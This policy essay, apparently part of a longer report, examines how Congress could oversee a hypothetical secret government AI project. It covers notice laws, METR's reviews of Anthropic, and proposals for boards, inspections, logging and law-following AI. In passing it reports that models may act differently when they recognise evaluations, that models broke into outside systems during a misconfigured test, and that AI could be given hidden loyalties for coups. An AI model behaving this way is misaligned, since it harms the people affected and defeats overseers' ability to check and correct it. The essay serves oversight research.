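Even outsiders with good access find this step hard to recognize. In the fall of 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had at least set a threshold that outsiders could argue about, while the notice laws contain nothing similar.

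### The NSA gets a copy

The CIA would normally have to tell Congress before moving Alder's model out of its controlled access program. The agency could skip the notice if it decided it had to act on an urgent counterintelligence problem or keep access to the model during a reorganization.

The Defense Department has no equivalent duty. Under the U.S. Code, it must normally give the defense committees 14 days' notice before changing a special access program's classification, but handing over a copy might not change the classification. The intelligence committees would probably hear of Alder only when the NSA reported a significant new activity, a year after training began.

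The next steps in oversight depend on how the NSA uses the model. Sorting foreign messages is an intelligence activity, so both intelligence committees must know about it. If the messages came from surveillance under FISA, the court could examine how the model picks out Americans, as it examined the FBI's search filters. Deeks expects the court to ask what data an AI system was trained on and how often it makes mistakes. Patel (2025), in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, is less sure it would, and suggests Congress require the government to disclose this information.

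Breaking into a foreign network to steal information is also an intelligence activity. A break-in meant as covert action would need a presidential finding, but the finding would not have to describe how the software was tested. If the military carries out the operation, the defense committees may hear about it instead of the intelligence committees.

| Step | Defense Department program | CIA program | Role for a court |
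|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Defense committees, 30 days before | Intelligence and appropriations committees and party leaders, before creation | Only if the training data came from FISA surveillance |
| AI research | No new notice | Next briefing, within six months | None |
| Transfer to the NSA | No transfer rule | Notice before the transfer, with two exceptions | None |
| Use by the NSA | Intelligence committees; a finding for covert action | Intelligence committees; a finding for covert action | FISA court, for surveillance under its orders |

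### What each committee would see

In the Defense Department version, the armed services committees would know about the training but might not learn what the NSA did with the model. The intelligence committees would know about the NSA's operations but might never have examined the training. A flaw introduced in training could cause harm a year later in an operation that different legislators supervise.

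The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence already has this problem with space programs. In August 2026, it complained that the separation between military and intelligence programs impeded oversight. Its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also describes a partial solution. Once a year, the heads of the spy satellite agency and the Space Force brief the committee together, and they must make all compartmented information on the subject available. A joint briefing could work for AI too, but the committee could ask for one only if it knew that Alder existed.

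Only the appropriations committees would hear about the training in both versions. They are well placed to stop a program, but their main job is to decide how much money each program gets. The satellite that the Senate intelligence committee tried to end in 2004 survived because appropriators kept funding it. Some senators sit on both the intelligence committee and a defense committee and might notice the connection, but they might not be able to discuss it with colleagues who had access to only one side.

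### The double black box

Deeks calls secret programs that use AI a "double black box." The first box is classification, which keeps outsiders from seeing what officials do. The second is the model, because its users and even its programmers generally cannot tell why it produced a particular answer.

Suppose Alder's model identifies a foreign engineer as a malware writer, and the NSA attacks the wrong person's computers. In an ordinary case, a committee could read the analyst's notes and ask about the analyst's reasoning. Here the analyst might truthfully reply that the model had ranked the engineer first. Deeks argues in Just Security that this makes it harder to tell whether an action was legal, whether the advice behind it was sound, and who was responsible for a mistake.

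Patel accepts the diagnosis but questions whether reports to Congress would solve the problem. It is unclear whether legislators should receive the training data, the model's outputs, an inventory of both, or simulations of the system's behavior, and they may not have the expertise to use any of it. Patel also points out that the laws on covert action and war powers assume separate events that officials can report one at a time. A military AI system may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of the system's decisions or failures officials must report.

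The second box, the model's opacity, is less of an obstacle than the metaphor suggests, because investigators could test the model without understanding its internal workings. Overseers have never been able to read intelligence officers' minds either, and have judged them by their records and results. With a model, investigators could also run a test that would be impossible with a person, giving it the engineer's file a thousand times, changing only the nationality or the employer, and checking whether its answer changed.

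The main weakness of such tests is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that Anthropic's models may recognize evaluations more often than the company believes. More generally, Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that such methods can develop. Secrecy would therefore make Alder's model harder to understand, because fewer researchers could study it or check each other's work.

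Congress has few people who could do the testing. Current public figures on how many intelligence committee staff have technical training are hard to find. The War on the Rocks estimate that often fewer than ten people can examine a single issue includes people without technical training. In a 2021 Just Security article, Stone described committees that commonly assigned staff by agency, often with one person covering everything an agency did. She recommended assigning them by subject instead, so that someone could specialize in AI. The Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would create fellowships at technology companies for agency employees, which could widen the gap in technical knowledge between them and the committee staff who oversee them.

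### Who would raise the alarm?

Most discoveries in the history of intelligence oversight began with someone who objected or leaked. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a Lawfare article by legal scholars, warns that AI could replace many of those people. Officials may refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prosecution, and some go to the press. The article predicts that AI systems would by default do neither, because the government would design them to obey and to protect its secrets. Officials might therefore give their most controversial work to AI.

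If Alder's model replaced most of the analysts in an office, the engineers who maintain it might still notice an abuse. But there would be fewer engineers than there had been analysts, and they might understand the software better than the operation. The scholars ask whether designers could make government AI report serious violations to Congress automatically. This is possible in principle, but the agency under supervision would probably control the software and could change what it reported.

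A harder problem arises when nobody in the program knows that something is wrong. Anthropic had such a case in 2026. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic told its Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake connected some of the models to the real internet, and they broke into other organizations' systems.

Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and, on July 30, announced three incidents. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that those records revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other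 case as serious.

The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months, although the company had kept the records. If Alder had the same problem, its managers could honestly tell a committee in the spring that they knew of no unauthorized access. The law requires intelligence agencies to report a "significant intelligence failure", but they can report only failures they have found. Whistleblowers would not know about an unnoticed failure either. Preparing to show records to outsiders helped uncover this incident, which is a good argument for requiring an agency to hand over original records as well as give briefings.

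### What METR could and could not establish

METR's work at Anthropic shows what technically skilled reviewers can do with different amounts of access. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report, so they could judge whether its reasoning made sense but could not check it against the underlying records. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

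METR thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. It did not think the company's evidence was enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and it doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A committee told only that METR agreed the risk was low would miss these caveats, which matter most because the main reason for reassurance would weaken as models became more capable.

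METR had much more access for its study of AI research, published on November 5. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it would not have settled the question.

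METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had redacted the evidence and whether the redactions affected METR's conclusions. Reviewers of a classified program might not be allowed to disclose even that. Senators can face similar limits. Ron Wyden, for example, could not describe the activities he opposed in the 2027 intelligence bill.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to internal systems as its own risk team, with no company veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*). Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that such an arrangement amounts to real oversight, arguing that METR has too few staff, has close social ties to people at AI companies and holds no power that Anthropic cannot take away.

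The last point is the most serious. A congressional committee can issue subpoenas and does not depend on an agency's permission to exist, but it has few people who could do METR's work. METR can also compare companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A committee may have no second program to compare with Alder.

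### How much can change between briefings

METR tracks AI progress by measuring models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026.

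If this continues, the time horizon after *t* months will be 2^(*t*/3.6) times as long. The table compares that growth with some intervals in the notice laws.

| Interval | Where the law uses it | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Wait before a new special access program starts | 1.2 times |
| 180 days | Limit before the President must reconsider restricting a briefing to the Gang of Eight | 3.1 times |
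| Six months | Longest gap between briefings on a controlled access program | 3.2 times |
| One year | List of active compartments in controlled access programs | 10 times |

Suppose a committee learned in January that Alder's model could complete 27-hour tasks. On this trend, by the next briefing in July it could complete tasks of about 86 hours, or roughly two working weeks. A member who relied on the January briefing just before then would greatly underestimate the model. In the Defense Department version, the intelligence committees might first hear of Alder after a year, when the length of tasks it could complete would have grown tenfold.

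Independent reviews have the same difficulty. METR's November 5 review judged the risk from models that Anthropic had on July 15. That gap of nearly four months is slightly longer than one doubling.

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to account for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, so time horizons would still grow roughly 8 to 13 times in a year. The horizons were much less certain than the doubling time. The reanalysis also didn't test whether METR had recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, in which case the true doubling time could be different.

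The measure's meaning for oversight is less clear. Most of the tasks involve software, and a computer can usually check the answers. A model that can do tasks ten times as long is not necessarily ten times as useful or as dangerous, and a model that completes a task half the time is not reliable enough for many intelligence operations. Models also do worse at work that depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Time horizons do not show whether a model follows orders, hides mistakes or has access to weapons, which a committee would need to know.

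The growth figures show that a fixed schedule is a poor way to decide when Congress needs to hear about an AI program, though they don't show that twice-yearly briefings are always too slow. A briefing could take place a week before an important new ability appears, and the next one would come six months later.

### Where AI is easier to oversee

Alder would be easier to oversee than a network of spies in some ways. Its computers could record every instruction, answer and action, whereas the Church Committee had to ask elderly officials what hints about assassination had meant. With complete logs, investigators could search for a problem that nobody had thought of at the time, as Anthropic did with its January incident.

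But logs help only if the program keeps them and lets overseers read the originals. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic also disclosed, in its August report, a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. In the interrogation program, the CIA destroyed its videotapes. An agency could delete Alder's logs faster than the CIA destroyed those tapes, unless someone outside the program held a copy.

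Training also requires many specialized chips at a few large sites. Inspectors could find out how many chips a site had and compare that with the work its managers reported. This would not reveal what the model was learning, but it could expose a second, undisclosed training run. The comparison would be much less useful after training, when the NSA could run copies of the model in other buildings.

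Congress could also notice Alder through the cost of all this equipment. The administration requested $81.9 billion for the National Intelligence Program for fiscal 2027, and a large AI project would be harder to hide in that budget than a small team of interrogators. But most members may not learn of even a very expensive program, since a few congressional leaders passed the Manhattan Project's funding without telling the rest. A company might also pay for the training and recover its costs later through a contract, in which case Congress could see the largest bill only after the model existed.

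AI could also help with the staff shortage. A small committee team could have a model read millions of log entries and send the suspicious ones to a person, much as Anthropic used Claude. The Lawfare article asks whether AI tools could audit the government's systems without revealing sensitive information. If they could, agencies would have less reason to refuse access. The committee would need a model that the program's managers did not control, and preferably one that Alder had not helped to build, because related models might miss the same mistakes.

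Alder would be easiest to stop during training, when its managers would need money and electricity every day and could pause the work without endangering an agent abroad. But the committees cannot order a pause, and a law cutting off the money might come too late to stop the training. The law would also have to cover use of the finished model, because the agency could keep running it for much less than it had cost to train.

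## 2024–2026: Proposals to adapt the design to AI

Under current law, Congress could learn of Project Alder but be unable to check what officials said about it or stop it in time. Since 2024, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several remedies. Congress could also revive two bodies that it abolished or stopped funding, or copy the way Norway and the Netherlands inspect their intelligence services.

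| Option | Who would look | What would start a review | What they could do | Past failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent advisory board | Outside experts with clearances | Notice of an existing or planned AI system | Recommend changes or an end to its use | Bulk phone records, collected for years without outside review |
| Technical board | AI safety experts | Each new stage of training or use | Refuse permission to continue | Overseers told only after a program had begun |
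| Approval by Congress | Both chambers | A request to use AI in a sensitive role | Withhold permission | Notice laws that include no veto |
| Joint committee | Members of both chambers | Required notice, or its own questions | Delay decisions and write legislation | Committees that each see part of a program |
| Direct inspection | Independent inspectors | Their own choice | Criticize; in some Dutch cases, stop an activity | Reliance on agency briefings |
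| Logs and automatic flags | A committee, court or auditor | Suspicious behavior by an AI system | Investigate | Destroyed tapes and uncounted searches |
| Law-following AI | The AI system | An illegal instruction | Refuse | Officials who carried out unlawful programs |

### An advisory board for national security AI

Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, published while Joe Biden was president, proposes a board modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Each agency would name a senior official to tell the board about every existing or planned national security AI system. The board could then examine the training data, the test results and the model, beginning with the decision to deploy it.

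The original board would have been far too small for this work. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, only one of them identified as a technologist, and only its chair worked full time. The article therefore recommends full-time members, higher pay for technical staff and a much larger budget. It also recommends that the board be independent of the agencies, because agency leaders often sideline their own civil liberties offices.

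The new board would be independent of the agencies, but the President could still remove its members, as he did with three members of the existing board in 2025. The new board could recommend that an agency stop using a system but could not require it. Such advice can matter, since Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records the year after the existing board called it unlawful. But a leak had already made that program public. An agency could ignore secret advice about Alder with few political consequences.

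### A technical board with the power to stop training

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a stronger board for a government project to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Congress would give the board, made up of civilian technical experts, legal power over the project. Board members would have the same access to people, information and data centers as on-site contractors.

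Before the project could continue past certain points, its technical staff would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. The suggested points are:

- before the main training run begins;
- after that run, before further training;
- before staff use the model inside the project, for example to speed up research;
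- before the model gets access to new systems, data or computing power.

Alder's managers would therefore have needed a vote before using the model for AI research. The Defense Department version requires no new notice for that use. Staff would also report to the board at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Reports would come more often when the technology moved faster, which a fixed schedule of briefings cannot ensure.

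The plan would let even junior technical staff halt a training run by calling a designated colleague. They might have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. A saboteur or a nervous engineer could keep stopping the work. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts some of that risk, and offers a weaker version in which staff can only request a pause. The immediate halt seems better, because losing an hour of training does little harm compared with the accidents a halt is meant to prevent.

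Long pauses are harder to defend if a rival country is close behind. The plan partly addresses this with a single national project, which would have no domestic competitors and so could set one standard for stopping. It would also fund ways to verify an international agreement to slow down. But Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses are likely. Officials who had started the project to beat China would be under great pressure to lower the standard rather than pause.

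The plan also does little to inform legislators. Warnings would go to the board, executive officials and internal auditors. Congress could create a powerful overseer and still know little about the project unless the law also required the board to report its votes to the intelligence committees.

### What the Constitution lets Congress block

Congress could not give one of its committees the power to cancel a training run, because the Supreme Court ruled against legislative vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa. An immigration judge let him remain in the United States, but the House overruled that decision in 1975 with a resolution, under a law that allowed either chamber to do so. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the President. That reasoning also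 rules out a veto by both chambers acting without the President.

Congress can still require officials to give notice and wait, as it does for special access programs. During the wait, Congress can pass a bill to stop the program, but the President can veto it.

A board with binding power raises a different constitutional problem. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Court held that Congress cannot give executive power to an official whom Congress can remove. A board that could halt a government project would therefore probably have to belong to the executive branch. After the Court's June 2026 decision on the Federal Trade Commission, the President could probably fire the board's members. Congress could protect the overseers from being fired by the President by placing them in the legislative branch, but they could then only investigate and report.

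O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress ban certain kinds of AI from a list of sensitive government functions and decide on any exceptions itself. An agency that wanted an exception would submit a description of the system, its test results, its safeguards and its authorized users. Congress could then approve that system by passing an ordinary law. *Chadha* should not be an obstacle, because both chambers would vote and the President would sign.

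O'Keefe's plan would also keep an AI system banned until Congress approves it, whereas the notice laws let a secret program go ahead unless Congress acts. This makes gridlock a serious objection. Congress let Section 702 expire in 2026 even though leading members of both parties wanted to keep it, and it might leave a useful and safe AI system waiting for years. O'Keefe accepts that Congress is dysfunctional but thinks automating the executive branch without stronger oversight would be worse. Congress could also approve routine updates in advance, so agencies would not need a new law for every change.

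The list might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Congress would approve development and testing in advance, because agencies need a working system before they can ask to use it. Alder's training would therefore go ahead without a vote, and so might its research on a successor if officials called that development. The NSA's foreign hacking might not be on the list either. O'Keefe's plan would protect Americans from misuse of a finished system, but it would do less than the technical board to address dangers during development.

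### Experts and a committee of Congress's own

Members would need technical advice to judge such a request. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress created in 1972 and stopped funding in 1995, studied new technologies for committees, but its reports often took a year or more. O'Keefe proposes a new body with some features of committee staff, provisionally called the Congressional AI Research Office. Its cleared experts would examine classified proposals on secure computers, check the agencies' tests and let members try out prototypes.

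Each party would have its own experts in the office, and the two would share some nonpartisan staff. This would help a minority that the majority had shut out, as happened to Senator Wyden in 2026. It could also produce two conflicting accounts of the same secret evidence, as in 2018, when the two parties on the House committee released opposing memos on Carter Page. That risk would be lower if the shared staff established the basic facts before the parties argued about them.

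Forethought, a research organization, proposes giving the Government Accountability Office more capacity to audit national security AI. This would use an auditor Congress already has, but extra staff would achieve little without access to the programs. The office stopped auditing the CIA in 1962 because the CIA would not give it enough information.

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy is the obvious model for a joint committee that could follow a program like Alder from training to use. A new version could draw members from the intelligence, armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and have a permanent technical staff. Under *Chadha*, it could not have the old committee's veto, but it could still have waiting periods, control over AI legislation and a statutory right to information.

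Critics of wider briefings would worry about leaks. With eighteen members, like the old one, the new committee would be smaller than the two intelligence committees combined, but it would reduce the number of people informed only if other committees gave up their own briefings. Congress declined to make a similar change after the September 11 attacks, partly because committees rarely give up power willingly.

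Capture is a bigger concern, because the atomic energy committee came to promote the program it supervised. Congress could limit members' terms, give a different committee control over spending on new AI projects, and guarantee the minority its own investigators. Term limits would leave the committee with less experience, but a permanent technical staff could partly make up for that.

### Searching the agencies' own computers

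Norway's parliament elects the seven members of the EOS Committee, named after the Norwegian initials for the intelligence, surveillance and security services it oversees. Members may not be sitting legislators or have worked for the services. According to its *Annual report for 2025* (2026), they can search the services' systems directly, without having to rely on briefings, and do not tell the services what they are searching for. The committee carried out 18 inspections in 2025 and opened 26 cases on its own initiative. It cannot give the services orders, and it does not judge whether their work is effective.

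A recent case shows what this access can achieve. Norwegian law lets the intelligence service store metadata from cross-border internet traffic in bulk, but it can store the content of messages only for specific targets. On December 20, 2024, the committee asked how the service kept the two apart. In January 2025, the service found that it had been storing the subject lines of emails, which count as content. It switched off the responsible software module, found two more in April, and did not fully stop the storage until about September. It then deleted the data without measuring how much it had collected. It is unclear when the storage began.

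The EOS Committee's *Special Report on unlawful data storage* (2025) criticized the service for breaking the law and not doing enough to prevent it. The service replied that its internal controls had found the problem and that it had never analyzed the subject lines for intelligence. It also pointed out that the committee has access cards and workstations on its premises, so it could follow the case almost as it happened. The committee's question may have prompted the discovery, but the timing does not prove it. Even with direct access, the committee found the service's list of stored data too long and too poorly documented to assess properly.

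The Dutch review committee, the CTIVD, has similar access. According to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), it can enter the services' premises, question staff under oath and hire outside experts. A separate body, the TIB, reviews ministers' permission for the most intrusive methods before the services use them, and its decisions are binding. The TIB assessed 4,445 requests in 2024. Since July 2024 the CTIVD has also had binding powers over some cyber operations and over how long the services may use certain bulk data.

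In June 2026, CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) reported that staff at the civilian and military services had been able to open restricted data without authorization. The bulk datasets mostly concern people the services have no interest in. The CTIVD published the report in full. In AIVD and MIVD's *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets* (2026), the responsible ministers accepted most of the recommendations, including better logs of who had opened what. They refused to assess the privacy risks of combining datasets, although AI makes this easier to do. They also said the services had reported some of the incidents themselves.

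Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026) concluded from the report that the services appear to be training their own AI on such data. The CTIVD announced a separate inquiry into the services' use of AI in September 2025. Its bulk data inquiry had taken 21 months. METR estimated in November 2026 that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, a pace at which they would double almost six times during an inquiry of that length. An inspector of Alder would have to publish partial findings much sooner.

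Direct inspection would suit Alder because much of the evidence would be on computers. Inspectors could repeat the model's tests and check its logs and chip use at the project's own site, which would limit the risk of leaks. But the CIA searched Senate investigators' files on a network it controlled, so an American version would need workstations and search records that the inspected agency could not read. A President might also claim constitutional authority to refuse access, and Congress would have to make funding conditional on access.

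### Records and automatic alarms

Inspectors can examine only the records an agency has kept. In July 2026, Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposed that agencies log all their use of AI and treat the logs as federal records, which officials generally may not destroy without permission from the National Archives. This would address the problem of agencies destroying records, as the CIA did with its interrogation tapes. Logging could also have shown how often FBI staff used the search filter that kept no count of its use.

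Forethought also proposes that software automatically report suspicious AI behavior, ideally to a body such as the FISA court or a congressional committee. A committee seems the better choice because the court's judges rule on applications and have no investigators to follow up on a warning. The FISA court could still receive reports about violations of its own orders.

False alarms could overwhelm either body. Suppose government systems take ten million actions a day and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000. A committee would receive 1,000 false alarms daily, more than its staff could investigate. A second AI system could sort them, and staff could check the most serious ones along with a random sample of the rest. The committee would need to control the sorting. Otherwise, an agency could hide an abuse by adjusting what counted as suspicious.

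The logs would also be a valuable target for foreign spies. Keeping them at secure sites and sending the committee only relevant extracts would reduce this risk, but the committee would need the power to demand the originals. Forethought acknowledges that some of its proposed rules may slow the government's adoption of AI, and favors safeguards that do not seriously weaken the country against foreign rivals.

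People would still notice things that software missed. Forethought wants to make it easier for national security employees to take concerns to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse would protect staff who reasonably believe that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. The existing standard for contractors, "a substantial and specific danger", is hard to meet when experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. A representative could also present a worried employee's case without naming the employee. Neither proposal would help much if an accused official could still delay the complaint, as a whistleblower's lawyer said Tulsi Gabbard had done.

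### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the law of agency, under which a person who acts for someone else remains responsible for any crimes they commit while doing so. An official who replaced a reluctant analyst with such an AI system would still face a refusal to carry out illegal orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the government should verify that agents will obey the law before it gives them any power.

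O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal "only a first step" that leaves many important questions unanswered. O'Keefe later wrote that the law will always have gaps and that clever AI systems will be good at finding them. O'Keefe also wants Congress to examine individual systems before agencies use them, partly because a system that exploits a loophole is still following the law.

Other scholars doubt that human laws fit machines. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many crimes depend on intent, which is hard to apply to software, and that an act that is harmless when one person does it may do damage when AI systems repeat it at enormous scale. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) warns that it is already difficult to make current agents obey the law, and that the methods used on them may not work on faster and smarter ones.

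Secret programs add another difficulty, because someone must tell the system what the law means. If it accepted the executive branch's legal opinions, it would have carried out the Stellar Wind surveillance program because John Yoo had judged it lawful. If it deferred to the FISA court, it would have collected Americans' phone records for years before an appeals court found this unlawful. If it followed its own reading of the law over both, it might refuse a lawful order in an emergency. Law-following AI would be most useful against clear violations, such as destroying evidence that a court had ordered an agency to keep.

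Congress could also narrow what the law allows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) supports a bill that senators and representatives from both parties introduced in March 2026. The bill would require agencies to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages in Section 702 data or buying their personal data from commercial brokers. The foundation argues that such purchases matter more now that AI can combine millions of records into a detailed picture of someone's life. Warrants would slow some investigations, but overseers would have less to watch if agencies held less data about Americans.

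### Build safeguards into a central project, or avoid one?

In 2024 a congressional advisory commission on China called for a Manhattan Project-like program to develop AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make such a project safer if it happens, without taking a position on whether it is wise. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) advises governments to avoid a single central project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

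Forethought mainly worries that a few people could use advanced AI to seize power. They might control a workforce of AI systems loyal only to them, or secretly build that loyalty into systems that later run the armed forces. A central project would make this easier by giving one group far better models than anyone else had. Outsiders might be unable to detect hidden loyalties, and no other developer would have equally capable models to help check. Every agency would also depend on the same supplier, so one flaw could affect them all.

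Forethought also accepts that a central project could reduce racing between companies, spend more on safety and protect models better against theft. If a government did build one, Forethought would want several bodies to oversee it, including congressional committees, courts and ideally allied countries. It would also want legislators from every major party to receive information about the project, and no single official to be able to make too many decisions alone.

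On oversight alone, Forethought has the better argument. With several developers, evaluators can compare models, and companies can refuse the government's requests or warn Congress. A central project would lose most of these checks and rely on formal safeguards, which a President might ignore or remove. The notice laws do not require a private company to tell Congress about a dangerous model, but Congress could require companies to report without taking over their work. The case for a central project depends more on whether it would prevent theft or a reckless race, which cannot be judged from the history of intelligence oversight.

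In its 2026 proposals, Forethought argues that the government would probably design a central AI project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. It therefore recommends drafting a plan now, with outside audits and an expiry date. But a ready-made plan could also make the project easier to approve, even if a later President could remove its safeguards.
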